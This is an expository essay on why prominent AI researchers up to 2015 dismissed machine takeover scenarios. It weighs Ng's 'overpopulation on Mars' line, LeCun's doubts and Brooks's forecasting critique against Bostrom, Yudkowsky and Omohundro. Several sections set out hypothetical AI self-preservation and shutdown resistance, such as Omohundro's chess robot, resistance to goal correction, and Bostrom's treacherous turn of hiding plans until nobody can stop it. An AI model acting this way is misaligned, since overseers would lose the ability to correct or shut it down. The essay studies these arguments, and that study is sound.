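# Reasons prominent AI researchers gave for dismissing machine takeover scenarios, to 2015

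## The takeover argument as it stood by 2014

Up to 2015, many well-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) told journalists, survey-takers and their own professional society that machines taking control from humans was not worth worrying about. Their four main reasons were that machines with human abilities were a long way off, that the field had a record of failed promises, that the fear came from films, and that it credited machines with human motives. Did these researchers answer the argument for concern, or did they mainly defend the standing of their field? The argument concerns takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain lasting control over outcomes against human wishes, with or without anything like malice.

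The dispute became public in the second half of 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July and in the United States in September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). By the end of January 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had all given public warnings, and some AI researchers had replied in the press. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015) cites, among other articles, a Business Insider piece of 21 January with seven reasons why Musk was wrong and a *Popular Science* piece of 30 January headed "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". An open letter on research priorities for the field also appeared that January, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research, $1.5 million of it for a centre under Bostrom.

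The takeover argument was made well before the dispute over it began. Three of its main proponents had published their versions by the time the field's professional society convened a panel on such worries in 2008 and 2009.

### Five premises

Nobody wrote the argument down in exactly the following form, but every step has an author.

1. People will probably build human-level AI, meaning a machine that does most intellectual work at least as well as they do.
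2. Superintelligence may follow: machines that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field of thought.
3. Capability of that order confers power over outcomes.
4. The goals of such machines may differ from ours by default, and most goals favour self-preservation and the acquisition of resources.
5. Researchers can do useful work on the problem in advance.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a danger, and premise 5 makes it a reason to act. None of them includes a date. In a passage Brundage quotes, Bostrom summarized experts as giving human-level AI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. So a critic who shows that human-level AI is fifty years away has not refuted premises 1 to 4, and still has to explain why nobody should start work on the problem now.

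### Machines that design machines

The case for premise 1 was modest, claiming only that human-level machines could not be ruled out. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), writing for the Singularity Institute in San Francisco, conceded in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that nobody knew how to build such a machine or could be confident of seeing one within a few decades. They brought up the field's most notorious forecasts, made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and argued that past underestimates of the difficulty do not show that the work will never succeed. Researchers in 2010 had faster hardware, enormous datasets, more industry money and more neuroscience than their predecessors.

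The step to superintelligence goes back to two wartime codebreakers, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, a statistician. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", a passage Muehlhauser (2012) included in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good supplied a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later authors date to 1965, began with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, so Good did not oppose building one.

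The film-maker James Barrat reprints the famous passage of that paper in a book excerpt (Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". People often quote his line that this machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, but Barrat points out that they usually omit the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

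Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing pressures on the speed of such a process. Each improvement makes the machines better at finding further improvements, but the easiest ones go first. Bostrom's 2014 book, in Brundage's account, turned this into a ratio, in which intelligence grows at a rate given by the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Suppose the effort comes from the machine itself, and so rises in proportion to its intelligence *I*. If the recalcitrance *R* stays constant, then in suitable units d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*, and growth is exponential. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and growth is linear.

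Much therefore depends on *R*, which nobody had measured well. Brundage cites Katja Grace, a researcher who found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology strongly affects how fast it progresses. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that innovation is spread across so many places that no single project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Both objections are serious, and both concern the speed of the explosion and whether one project would outpace all others. A slow arrival would still be enough for premise 2, though it would weaken the case that a single system would end up in charge.

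Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, gave the fullest early explanation of why a very intelligent machine would have power, in a chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people should compare humans with mice. He complained that the word "intelligence" instead makes them think of a poor professor beside a rich executive, and so conclude that intelligence is no match for money or guns. Humans started without notable claws, teeth or armour, yet they invented both the guns and the money. On his scale, the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the line from amoeba to human. The analogy relies on one species, which also had large numbers and many generations to work with, so it supports the general claim that intelligence confers power better than it supports any account of how a particular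 machine would gain it.

Yudkowsky also insisted that an AI's power alone is no guide to its behaviour. In a passage reproduced in the Alignment Forum entry *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, he imagined someone reasoning that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out a motive for baking them, and the takeover argument likewise needs a separate premise about goals.

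### Goals without malice

Yudkowsky warned at length against attributing human drives to machines, years before critics made the same charge against people like him. His example was the old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not consider whether a giant insect would. Yudkowsky argued that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so asking "what would I do in its place?" reveals little about an AI. He and his colleagues warned that a machine may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. They dismissed a robot rebellion born of resentment as "the stuff of science fiction".

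Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the premise into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence, high or low, places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. A superintelligence might value only calculating the decimals of pi, and Bostrom thought such a machine would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

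The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened his paper on "basic AI drives" with the simplest illustration, a chess-playing robot (Omohundro 2008). Suppose the robot always picks the action from which it expects the most chess wins, and that if left on it would play another 1,000 games and win half of them. It can then expect 500 more wins if its owners leave it on and none if they switch it off tonight. An action that raises its chance of staying on by one percentage point is therefore worth five wins, and the robot will take that action unless it loses more than five wins elsewhere by doing so. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is Omohundro's. The calculation doesn't include fear, anger or a wish to live, and the result is the same whether or not the robot is conscious. The robot can also expect more wins if it copies itself onto other computers or takes over their processors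 to search more moves.

Omohundro's choice of words sometimes hurt his case. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", which invites the complaint that he was describing a person. Bostrom disliked even the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He observed that filing a tax return serves many human ends, yet nobody has a drive to do it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the abstract of the same paper, defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition describes what happens by default and leaves room for designers to prevent it.

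He also argued that advanced systems would come to act as consistent maximisers, like the robot in the sum. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and others can exploit it. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes. Omohundro inferred that a self-improving system would find and remove its own inconsistencies. Bostrom was more cautious, arguing that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistencies if it expects no one to exploit them. The convergence thesis does not depend on Omohundro's stronger claim.

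*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a machine would usually resist its owners' attempts to correct a bad goal. If someone tried to make the chess robot play checkers as well, it would resist because the change would mean less chess. The paper allows for exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for altering its goals, but treats them as rare. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that a machine with the goal of pleasing its sponsor might find that the surest method is to turn him into a grinning idiot, and might hide the plan until nobody could stop it, which he called a treacherous turn. If he was right, good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence that a strong one will behave well.

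The proponents qualified these claims. Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation applies to goals that extend into the future, and software that can duplicate itself need not protect any particular copy. An agent with strong rivals, or without cheap technology, may find that the drawbacks of acquiring more resources outweigh the benefits. But even a modest goal may not limit acquisition. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, if acquiring resources had no drawbacks for it, keep acquiring more to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

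*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, challenges the premise by arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so no amount of computing power would lead it to guard its power supply. This is right about a program that only searches chess positions. But Omohundro was describing systems that act in the world to reach a goal, and a robot of that sort may well be able to affect its own off-switch. His 2008 paper could not settle how many useful systems will be of that sort. Philosophers still work on the argument, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review in *Artificial Intelligence* under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking".

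### Work in advance

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already concluded that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *Why we need friendly AI* gives the reason for doing so early: people will create these machines, so they may have the chance to influence their goals.

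Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that computer scientists study programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals stable, that neuroscientists investigate copying the brains of particular people with known motives, and that others model the risks or improve forecasting and international cooperation. But they admitted that learning how to reduce the risk would become easier as advanced AI got closer, so they recommended starting with work whose benefits compound over time. Brundage, who admired Bostrom's book, found none of its better solutions detailed enough for anyone to implement soon. Premise 5 was the least developed part of the argument in 2014, which made it a reasonable place for critics to start.

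### What counts as an answer

By this report's own test, a dismissal engages the argument if it gives a reason against one of the premises as the proponents stated it.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, gave a reason against premise 2 in the *Popular Science* article. He suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that the same wall could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. He added that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses. If he had said only that superintelligence will never come, he would still have contested premise 2, and his claim would have had some value as expert testimony, but readers would have had no reasoning to check.

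Someone who raises a priority objection accepts that the risk may be real but holds that work on it now is premature or less useful than other work. This addresses the argument when the speaker explains why early work would be wasted, which is a reason against premise 5, but not when the speaker only says that the field has more pressing problems.

Other replies address claims that the proponents never made. Brundage complained of opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what present AI cannot do, when the argument was that safety is hard enough to justify starting work decades ahead. Denying that robots will come to hate us does not answer the argument either, because Yudkowsky and colleagues also denied it. Some replies only criticize the people who are worried, for their lack of training in the field, their taste in films or their appetite for publicity. Omohundro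 (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled listeners at his lectures who stood up, red in the face, and screamed. This is one side's account, although he says that videos of the lectures exist, and the listeners' anger has no bearing on whether a chess robot would resist being switched off.

Whether someone engaged with the takeover argument is a separate question from whether they were right. In 1965 Good judged that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the century, a failed forecast now listed on the website Boys Who Cried AI. He nonetheless supported his claim about an intelligence explosion with an argument whose steps a reader could accept or reject. Someone who dismisses the subject with a joke about killer robots has given no reason, even if no takeover ever comes. The correctness of a dismissal depends on events, some of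 them still ahead, but whether it engaged with the argument depends on what the speaker said and what proponents had published by then. Fast progress in AI after 2015 therefore cannot turn a reasoned objection from 2014 into an evasion.

The test also applies to statements, not to the people who made them. A reporter may quote one sentence from an hour's conversation and cut the speaker's reason, so a missing reason in a newspaper quotation is weak evidence that the speaker had none. It is stronger evidence in a long essay, where the writer chose what to leave out.

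## Public statements that human-level AI is too far off

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, that the sceptical AI researchers quoted in press articles kept making the same two points: nobody was anywhere near human-level AI or could see an obvious path to it, and a ban on AI research would be foolish. Alexander took the risk seriously, but he agreed with both points and thought the leading proponents of his view did too. If he was right, the two sides' disagreement cannot be explained solely by how far off human-level AI was.

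### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the objection in an interview with the news site Fusion, now available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. The interview was online by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) linked to it in a Robohub post with the same title.

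Ng said he could see no realistic path from the software he was building to software that would "turn evil". The reporter asked whether forty more years of faster computers would bring sentient AI. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. As evidence, he said that English-to-Chinese translation systems had already processed nearly all the existing parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in some very different way. The reporter remarked that this did not answer the question about forty years.

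Ng then said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonized Mars and be dying there from crowding and pollution, but nobody could do anything productive about it today. He said evil AI might be "hundreds" or "thousands" of years away, and was so distant that he did not know how to "productively work on that". He worried more that machines would displace workers, and do so much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers.

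The translation example is a good reason to think that the methods of 2015 would not be enough, but it does not show how long it would take to close the gap in learning efficiency. Researchers might need ten years or three hundred, and nothing Ng said in the interview helps a reader choose between the two.

Ng kept using the comparison for years, but the remarks he made with it changed. In December 2015 he took part in a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that he now spoke of overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. His main argument was that even the best forecasters cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London,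 replied that someone who is completely uncertain about everything past five years cannot rule out general AI in twenty years.

Shanahan's point is a stronger objection to Ng's Mars comparison than to his reluctance to start work. "Hundreds of years" is a long-range forecast, and Ng had just called such forecasts useless. But a researcher who cannot forecast at all may still reasonably complain that he doesn't know what to prepare for.

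Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that Ng said at the same symposium that he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to spend his own time on it. Conn and Krakovna both wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which had handled Musk's $10 million for safety research and had an interest in reporting agreement. But Ng said much the same to a business audience in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day after a Google program won at the board game Go. Higginbotham heard him repeat the Mars line there and reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) that he did not object to people starting committees on the subject, so long as he did not have to sit on one.

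Ng was less relaxed in an undated Quora answer, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. He wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but gave no example. In March 2017, he was still using the Mars comparison and saying "hundreds or thousands of years", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

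### LeCun's fog

Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, also thought the danger remote, but he was more willing to say that human-level machines would come. He told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time" and that people would eventually build some to rival humans. He thus granted premise 1 of the takeover argument, that people will probably build human-level AI, but he refused to give a date. He said that researchers with a new method feel as though they are speeding down a highway, when they are really driving through thick fog in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He thought this might be true of deep learning, the neural-network method on which he had built his reputation.

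LeCun also doubted the "singularity", a predicted point at which technological progress runs away from human control. He said that futurists assume no friction of the kind that bends exponential growth into an S-shaped curve. The simplest such curve follows d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*M*), where *M* is a ceiling. While *x* is small compared with *M*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential, so people on the early part of the curve cannot tell from their data where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. This counts against a rapid version of premise 2, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and resembles the worry about rising "recalcitrance" in Bostrom's ratio. It does not show that the ceiling is at or near human ability, however, and an S-curve with a higher ceiling would pass that level and continue for some time.

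A year later, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported LeCun as stressing that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence irrelevant for the foreseeable future. This fits badly with "a matter of time", but it is the magazine's paraphrase and so is poor evidence that he had changed his mind.

LeCun, whom Alexander called probably the most vocal sceptic of AI risk, nevertheless accepted a mild form of premise 5, that people can do useful work in advance. In May 2015 Alexander quoted a reply LeCun had written when asked to clarify his position. Even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far in the future, LeCun wrote, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He recalled the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering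 was in wide use, and added that there was "quite a bit of time".

LeCun became no more precise about how far off human-level AI was. At the December symposium he said that he did not want to talk about human-level intelligence because he did not know what the phrase meant. He compared the remaining work to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks visible and an unknown number hidden. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was at least "another few decades" away. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) until 2015, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that he and Bostrom had been saying the same about the timing all along, and that LeCun wrote as though he were disagreeing with someone.

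By "too far off", LeCun meant a few decades and Ng meant hundreds or thousands of years, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote of centuries. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who spoke at the same symposium as Ng and LeCun, had predicted in an earlier interview that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. A student who entered the field in 2015 could expect to still be working at the end of LeCun's few decades. Newspaper readers who learned only that experts thought the danger remote could not tell which of these timescales the experts meant.

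Yoshua Bengio described what AI still lacked and avoided giving dates. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people grossly overestimated recent progress and that many underestimated how much science remained to be done. He said machines still needed humans to label their training examples, and none could read a paragraph and then answer any question about it in a reasonable way. This list is more useful than a number of years because readers can later check how much of it researchers have completed. When Knight asked whether it was still important to consider the eventual consequences now, Bengio said "absolutely", though he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

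### Dates, futility and priorities

A researcher who says human-level AI is too far off to worry about may be predicting when it will arrive, judging that early work would be useless, or judging that other problems deserve the effort more. Ng made all three claims in a single interview. They have to be tested separately because they bear on different parts of the argument.

Premise 1 sets no deadline, so the claim that human-level AI is far off can only count against premise 5. Nobody needs to prepare now for a machine that is three centuries away, but the objection also depends on how long the preparation takes. The proponents did not expect human-level AI unusually soon. Alexander pointed out that Bostrom and Muehlhauser both expected it later than the researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, who on average gave it a 50% chance by 2040. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes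 about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) also said that leading AI scientists strongly expected it within the century but found the year very difficult to predict. Ng's estimate of "thousands" of years was an outlier, and he did not defend it.

Ng's statement that he did not know how to work on the problem productively addresses the argument, because it is a reason to doubt premise 5. In February 2015 it also fairly described a young field. By December, Legg could give the symposium a list of tasks: keeping a system's goals stable, making it possible to interrupt the system, containing it during tests, and turning thought experiments such as Bostrom's into formal problems. Any of these might have proved a waste of time, but a critic who still says that nobody can do anything useful needs to explain what is wrong with them.

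Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Palm Computing and of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, gave a different reason for waiting. He told readers of Fortune that there would be no intelligence explosion and no existential threat in the coming decades, and that "we can easily change direction should new existential threats appear". *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) reprinted the statement. If changing direction is that easy, delay does almost no harm, and premise 5 loses its urgency no matter when human-level AI arrives. But for this to hold, the danger must be visible early, and developers must be willing and able to stop when they see it. Bostrom argued that the danger might stay hidden, because a weak system could behave well until nobody can correct it, which he called the treacherous turn. The passage in Fortune does not address this argument, though it had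 little room to do so.

The claim that other problems matter more has no bearing on premise 1. It counts against premise 5 only if the two kinds of work compete for the same money or people, and there was little sign of that in 2015. Musk's $10 million was the best-known gift to safety research, while Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind alone, according to *Popular Science*. The two kinds of work also drew on different people, since economists who study unemployment would not otherwise have been proving theorems about stable goals. Ng's concern about jobs was reasonable, and Conn reports that almost every speaker at the symposium shared it. But in the Quora answer, Ng gave no evidence for his further claim that fear of AI was drawing resources away from such problems.

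### Counting back from arrival

Whether a distant date justifies waiting depends partly on how long preparation takes. If human-level AI arrives in year *A* and preparation takes *L* years, work must start by *A* − *L*. For example, if there is a 50% chance of arrival by 2040, as in the survey, and preparation takes 25 years, then to be ready by 2040, work must start by 2015, the year Ng first compared such work to worrying about Mars. The 25 years are only an illustration, since nobody knew how long preparation would take. The table gives the latest starting year for other values.

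| 50% chance of arrival by | Preparation takes 10 years | Preparation takes 25 years | Preparation takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2030 | 2015 | 1990 |
| 2065 | 2055 | 2040 | 2015 |
| 2115 | 2105 | 2090 | 2065 |
| 2315 | 2305 | 2290 | 2265 |

The bottom row best supports Ng. If human-level AI is three centuries away, people can safely leave the problem to their descendants under any of these preparation times. LeCun's "few decades" belongs in the top two rows, where the right time to start might already have passed or might be decades away, depending on *L*. A critic who gives such a date without addressing preparation has not shown that waiting is safe.

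These figures also make waiting look safer than it is. People who start in 2015, need the full 25 years and face a 50% chance of arrival by 2040 have a 50% chance of finishing too late. To cut that chance to 10%, they would have to start 25 years before the year by which arrival has a 10% chance. If that year were 2025, they should have started in 2000. Premise 5 therefore depends on how confidently a critic can rule out an early arrival, which a late central estimate does not establish.

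David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher in Chicago, thought that nobody could rule it out. In a blog post that Alexander quotes, he recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. McCarthy's remark gives no reason to favour any one way of spreading the probability over that range, and different ways produce very different odds. If every year is equally likely, the chance of arrival within 25 years is 20/495, or about 4%. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that five to ten years has the same chance as fifty to a hundred, the figure is ln(25/5)/ln(500/5), or about 35%.

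McAllester concluded that the uncertainty made it prudent to think about "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI with safe goals. But he also expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide an excellent test bed. If so, people could do some of the preparation after the first such machines arrived, and the starting dates in the table would be later.

### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered the claim about centuries in an Edge.org comment that Alexander also quotes. Russell recalled that Ernest Rutherford confidently asserted that nobody would ever feasibly extract atomic energy. Less than twenty-four hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction that makes it possible.

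The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible in his own field. But it is a single case, which Russell picked because the expert was wrong, and it leaves out the nine years between Szilard's idea in 1933 and the first working reactor in 1942. It is too little evidence to predict that breakthroughs will generally arrive suddenly. It works well enough against a critic who is certain that nothing can happen for centuries, because one counterexample is enough to undermine that kind of certainty.

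Russell later replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take (the unknown *L* in the subtraction above).

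He also thought the Mars comparison itself was misleading. It is persuasive partly because moving billions of people to Mars seems so unlikely, whereas governments and companies were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is fair, but it does not answer Ng's remark about productive work.

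The asteroid comparison also has a weakness. Astronomers could work out an asteroid's path and estimate its mass, so engineers would know roughly what they had to push. Ng believed that human-level AI would require algorithms nobody had yet invented. If so, the best answer to Russell is that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works. An engineer in 1850 could have done very little to prevent air crashes. Yudkowsky and colleagues had themselves conceded that reducing the risk would become easier as advanced AI got closer. If a month of work in 2035 achieves as much as a year of work in 2015, counting the years of delay exaggerates how much is lost by waiting.

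The strength of this answer depends on how much of the problem can be studied without a design, and Russell's group at Berkeley produced some evidence on that. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* describes the group's central idea, which is to build machines that are unsure what people want and treat human commands as evidence about it. For example, a robot might estimate that its plan has a 60% chance of helping its owner, worth +10, and a 40% chance of harming her, worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets her switch it off, and she knows whether the plan is harmful, she will stop a harmful plan and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let her switch it off. Omohundro's chess robot had no such reason because it was certain of its goal.

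The figures are invented, and the result depends on the owner judging correctly. But the calculation doesn't depend on what kind of algorithm runs the robot, so researchers could do this work before anyone knew how to build human-level AI. The work was still a long way from engineering. According to the review, Russell admitted that there was no working example of a system that could settle on the right range of human preferences to consider. The objection about unknown designs is therefore strong against detailed safety engineering in 2015, but considerably weaker against theoretical work by a few researchers. Alexander thought sceptics and believers already roughly agreed that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary problems and that nobody should panic.

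## Public appeals to failed forecasts and AI winters

Some critics of takeover scenarios cited the history of AI as well as its present limits. Researchers had promised thinking machines before, and the disappointment had led to "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell. People drew two lessons from this, that nobody can forecast human-level AI and that exaggerated claims destroy funding. Only the first can count against the takeover argument, because exaggerated claims could destroy funding even if machines were about to become dangerous.

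### Two winters

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original sources of these and many other forecasts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a funder then investigating the risks of advanced AI.

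The US government made the first large funding cut in 1966, cancelling its translation projects after an advisory committee found that machines could not translate general scientific text and had no immediate prospect of doing so. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a broader assessment of AI research. According to Maize's *How to fail and be successful*, he accused AI researchers of oversimplifying complex problems and neglecting the "combinatorial explosion", and said that twenty years of work had not had the promised impact in any domain. The explosion occurs because each added step multiplies the number of possible plans. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100 possible plans for two steps and ten billion for ten steps, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless on a real one. Britain ended its support for AI research at all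 but two universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA reduced its funding at about the same time.

Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The expert-systems market collapsed around then because many companies could not deliver what they had promised.

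Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce, the field had become locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration", and he worried that romantic expectations would again end in disappointment. Two years later, at a panel of senior researchers, Drew McDermott described a deep unease among colleagues who had been in AI for more than a few years. He urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter". Muehlhauser traces the term to that discussion, so AI researchers coined it themselves, near the height of a boom, to warn one another about what they said in public.

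The second winter is poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them. The search that produced the main collection of these forecasts found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when it would match an estimate of the brain's. The companies that failed in the late 1980s had oversold narrow business software.

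### LeCun's warning about hype

LeCun's best-known remark about the winters was a criticism of a start-up's claims, and it did not concern takeover scenarios either. In October 2013 Vicarious (2013), a San Francisco company, announced that its software could solve up to 90% of modern CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs. LeCun replied on Google+ that this was hype "of the worst kind" and that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Jeff (2013), a member of a mailing list for an open-source AI project, replied to a message that contained the whole post.

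LeCun said that people make wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and a backlash follows when they cannot deliver. He said this had happened twice to neural networks, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. He advised journalists to disbelieve vague claims from AI start-ups unless they came with leading results on widely accepted tests. Dileep George replied for Vicarious that the figure came from 10,000 CAPTCHAs downloaded from Google's service, and that results on standard tests would follow.

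The psychologist Gary Marcus soon quoted the post in the *New Yorker*. His article, *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (Marcus, 2014), replied to a series of excited *New York Times* stories about brain-like computers. He pointed out that the basic idea went back to the Perceptron, a 1957 learning machine that the *Times* had also greeted as a revolution. Marcus thought it unclear whether the new methods would produce human-level AI, and cited a Stanford program for judging film reviews that had rated an ironic but favourable review as very negative.

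LeCun had personal reasons to fear a backlash. He had worked on neural networks through what MIT Technology Review's *Teaching machines to understand us* calls two decades of "apathy and sometimes outright rejection". Others had also learned to be cautious. A member of the mailing list complained that AI researchers now needed extraordinary results to make even modest claims, and Jeff recommended promising little and delivering more.

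This is good advice about publicity, but it does not make human-level AI any more likely to arrive late. The researchers who dismissed neural networks, LeCun's own field, in the 1990s were wrong, and by 2013 Google and Baidu were using them in products. Experts have therefore been too pessimistic about AI as well as too optimistic, and the fact that they have often been wrong does not show which way they will err next. Whether fear of another winter also led researchers to play down takeover scenarios is a separate question about their motives.

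### Brooks and the 95 predictions

Rodney Brooks used the forecasting record as evidence against worrying. He had helped build the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner at iRobot and now ran Rethink Robotics. In a November 2014 essay, which Robohub reposted as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to "relax" and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years.

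Most of the essay gives technical reasons for expecting slow progress. Deep learning could find a category that matched cats in videos, but it could not explain what a cat is or how cats differ from dogs. The Roomba could not tell a person from any other obstacle. Researchers had spent twenty years on Cyc, a project to write down common sense in logical sentences, without producing a system that had even a simple understanding of the world. Brooks also argued that faster computers would not be enough. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before anyone made one land on a branch as birds do, and the advance came mainly from a better mathematical understanding of stalling. He also raised an objection unrelated to timing, that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own.

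These are real reasons to doubt an early arrival, but they do not yield a number of years. Brooks still gave an estimate, writing that the work would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". Shortly afterwards he called the time scale of AI "a completely open question", citing a study of 95 predictions. He concluded from the study that nobody knows, that forecasters just guess, and that "most predictions have been outright wrong".

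*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) began with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The study then compared the 62 predictions it classed as expert with the 33 it classed as non-expert.

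Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Forecasters most often expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after their forecast, as in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). Armstrong and Sotala rejected the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

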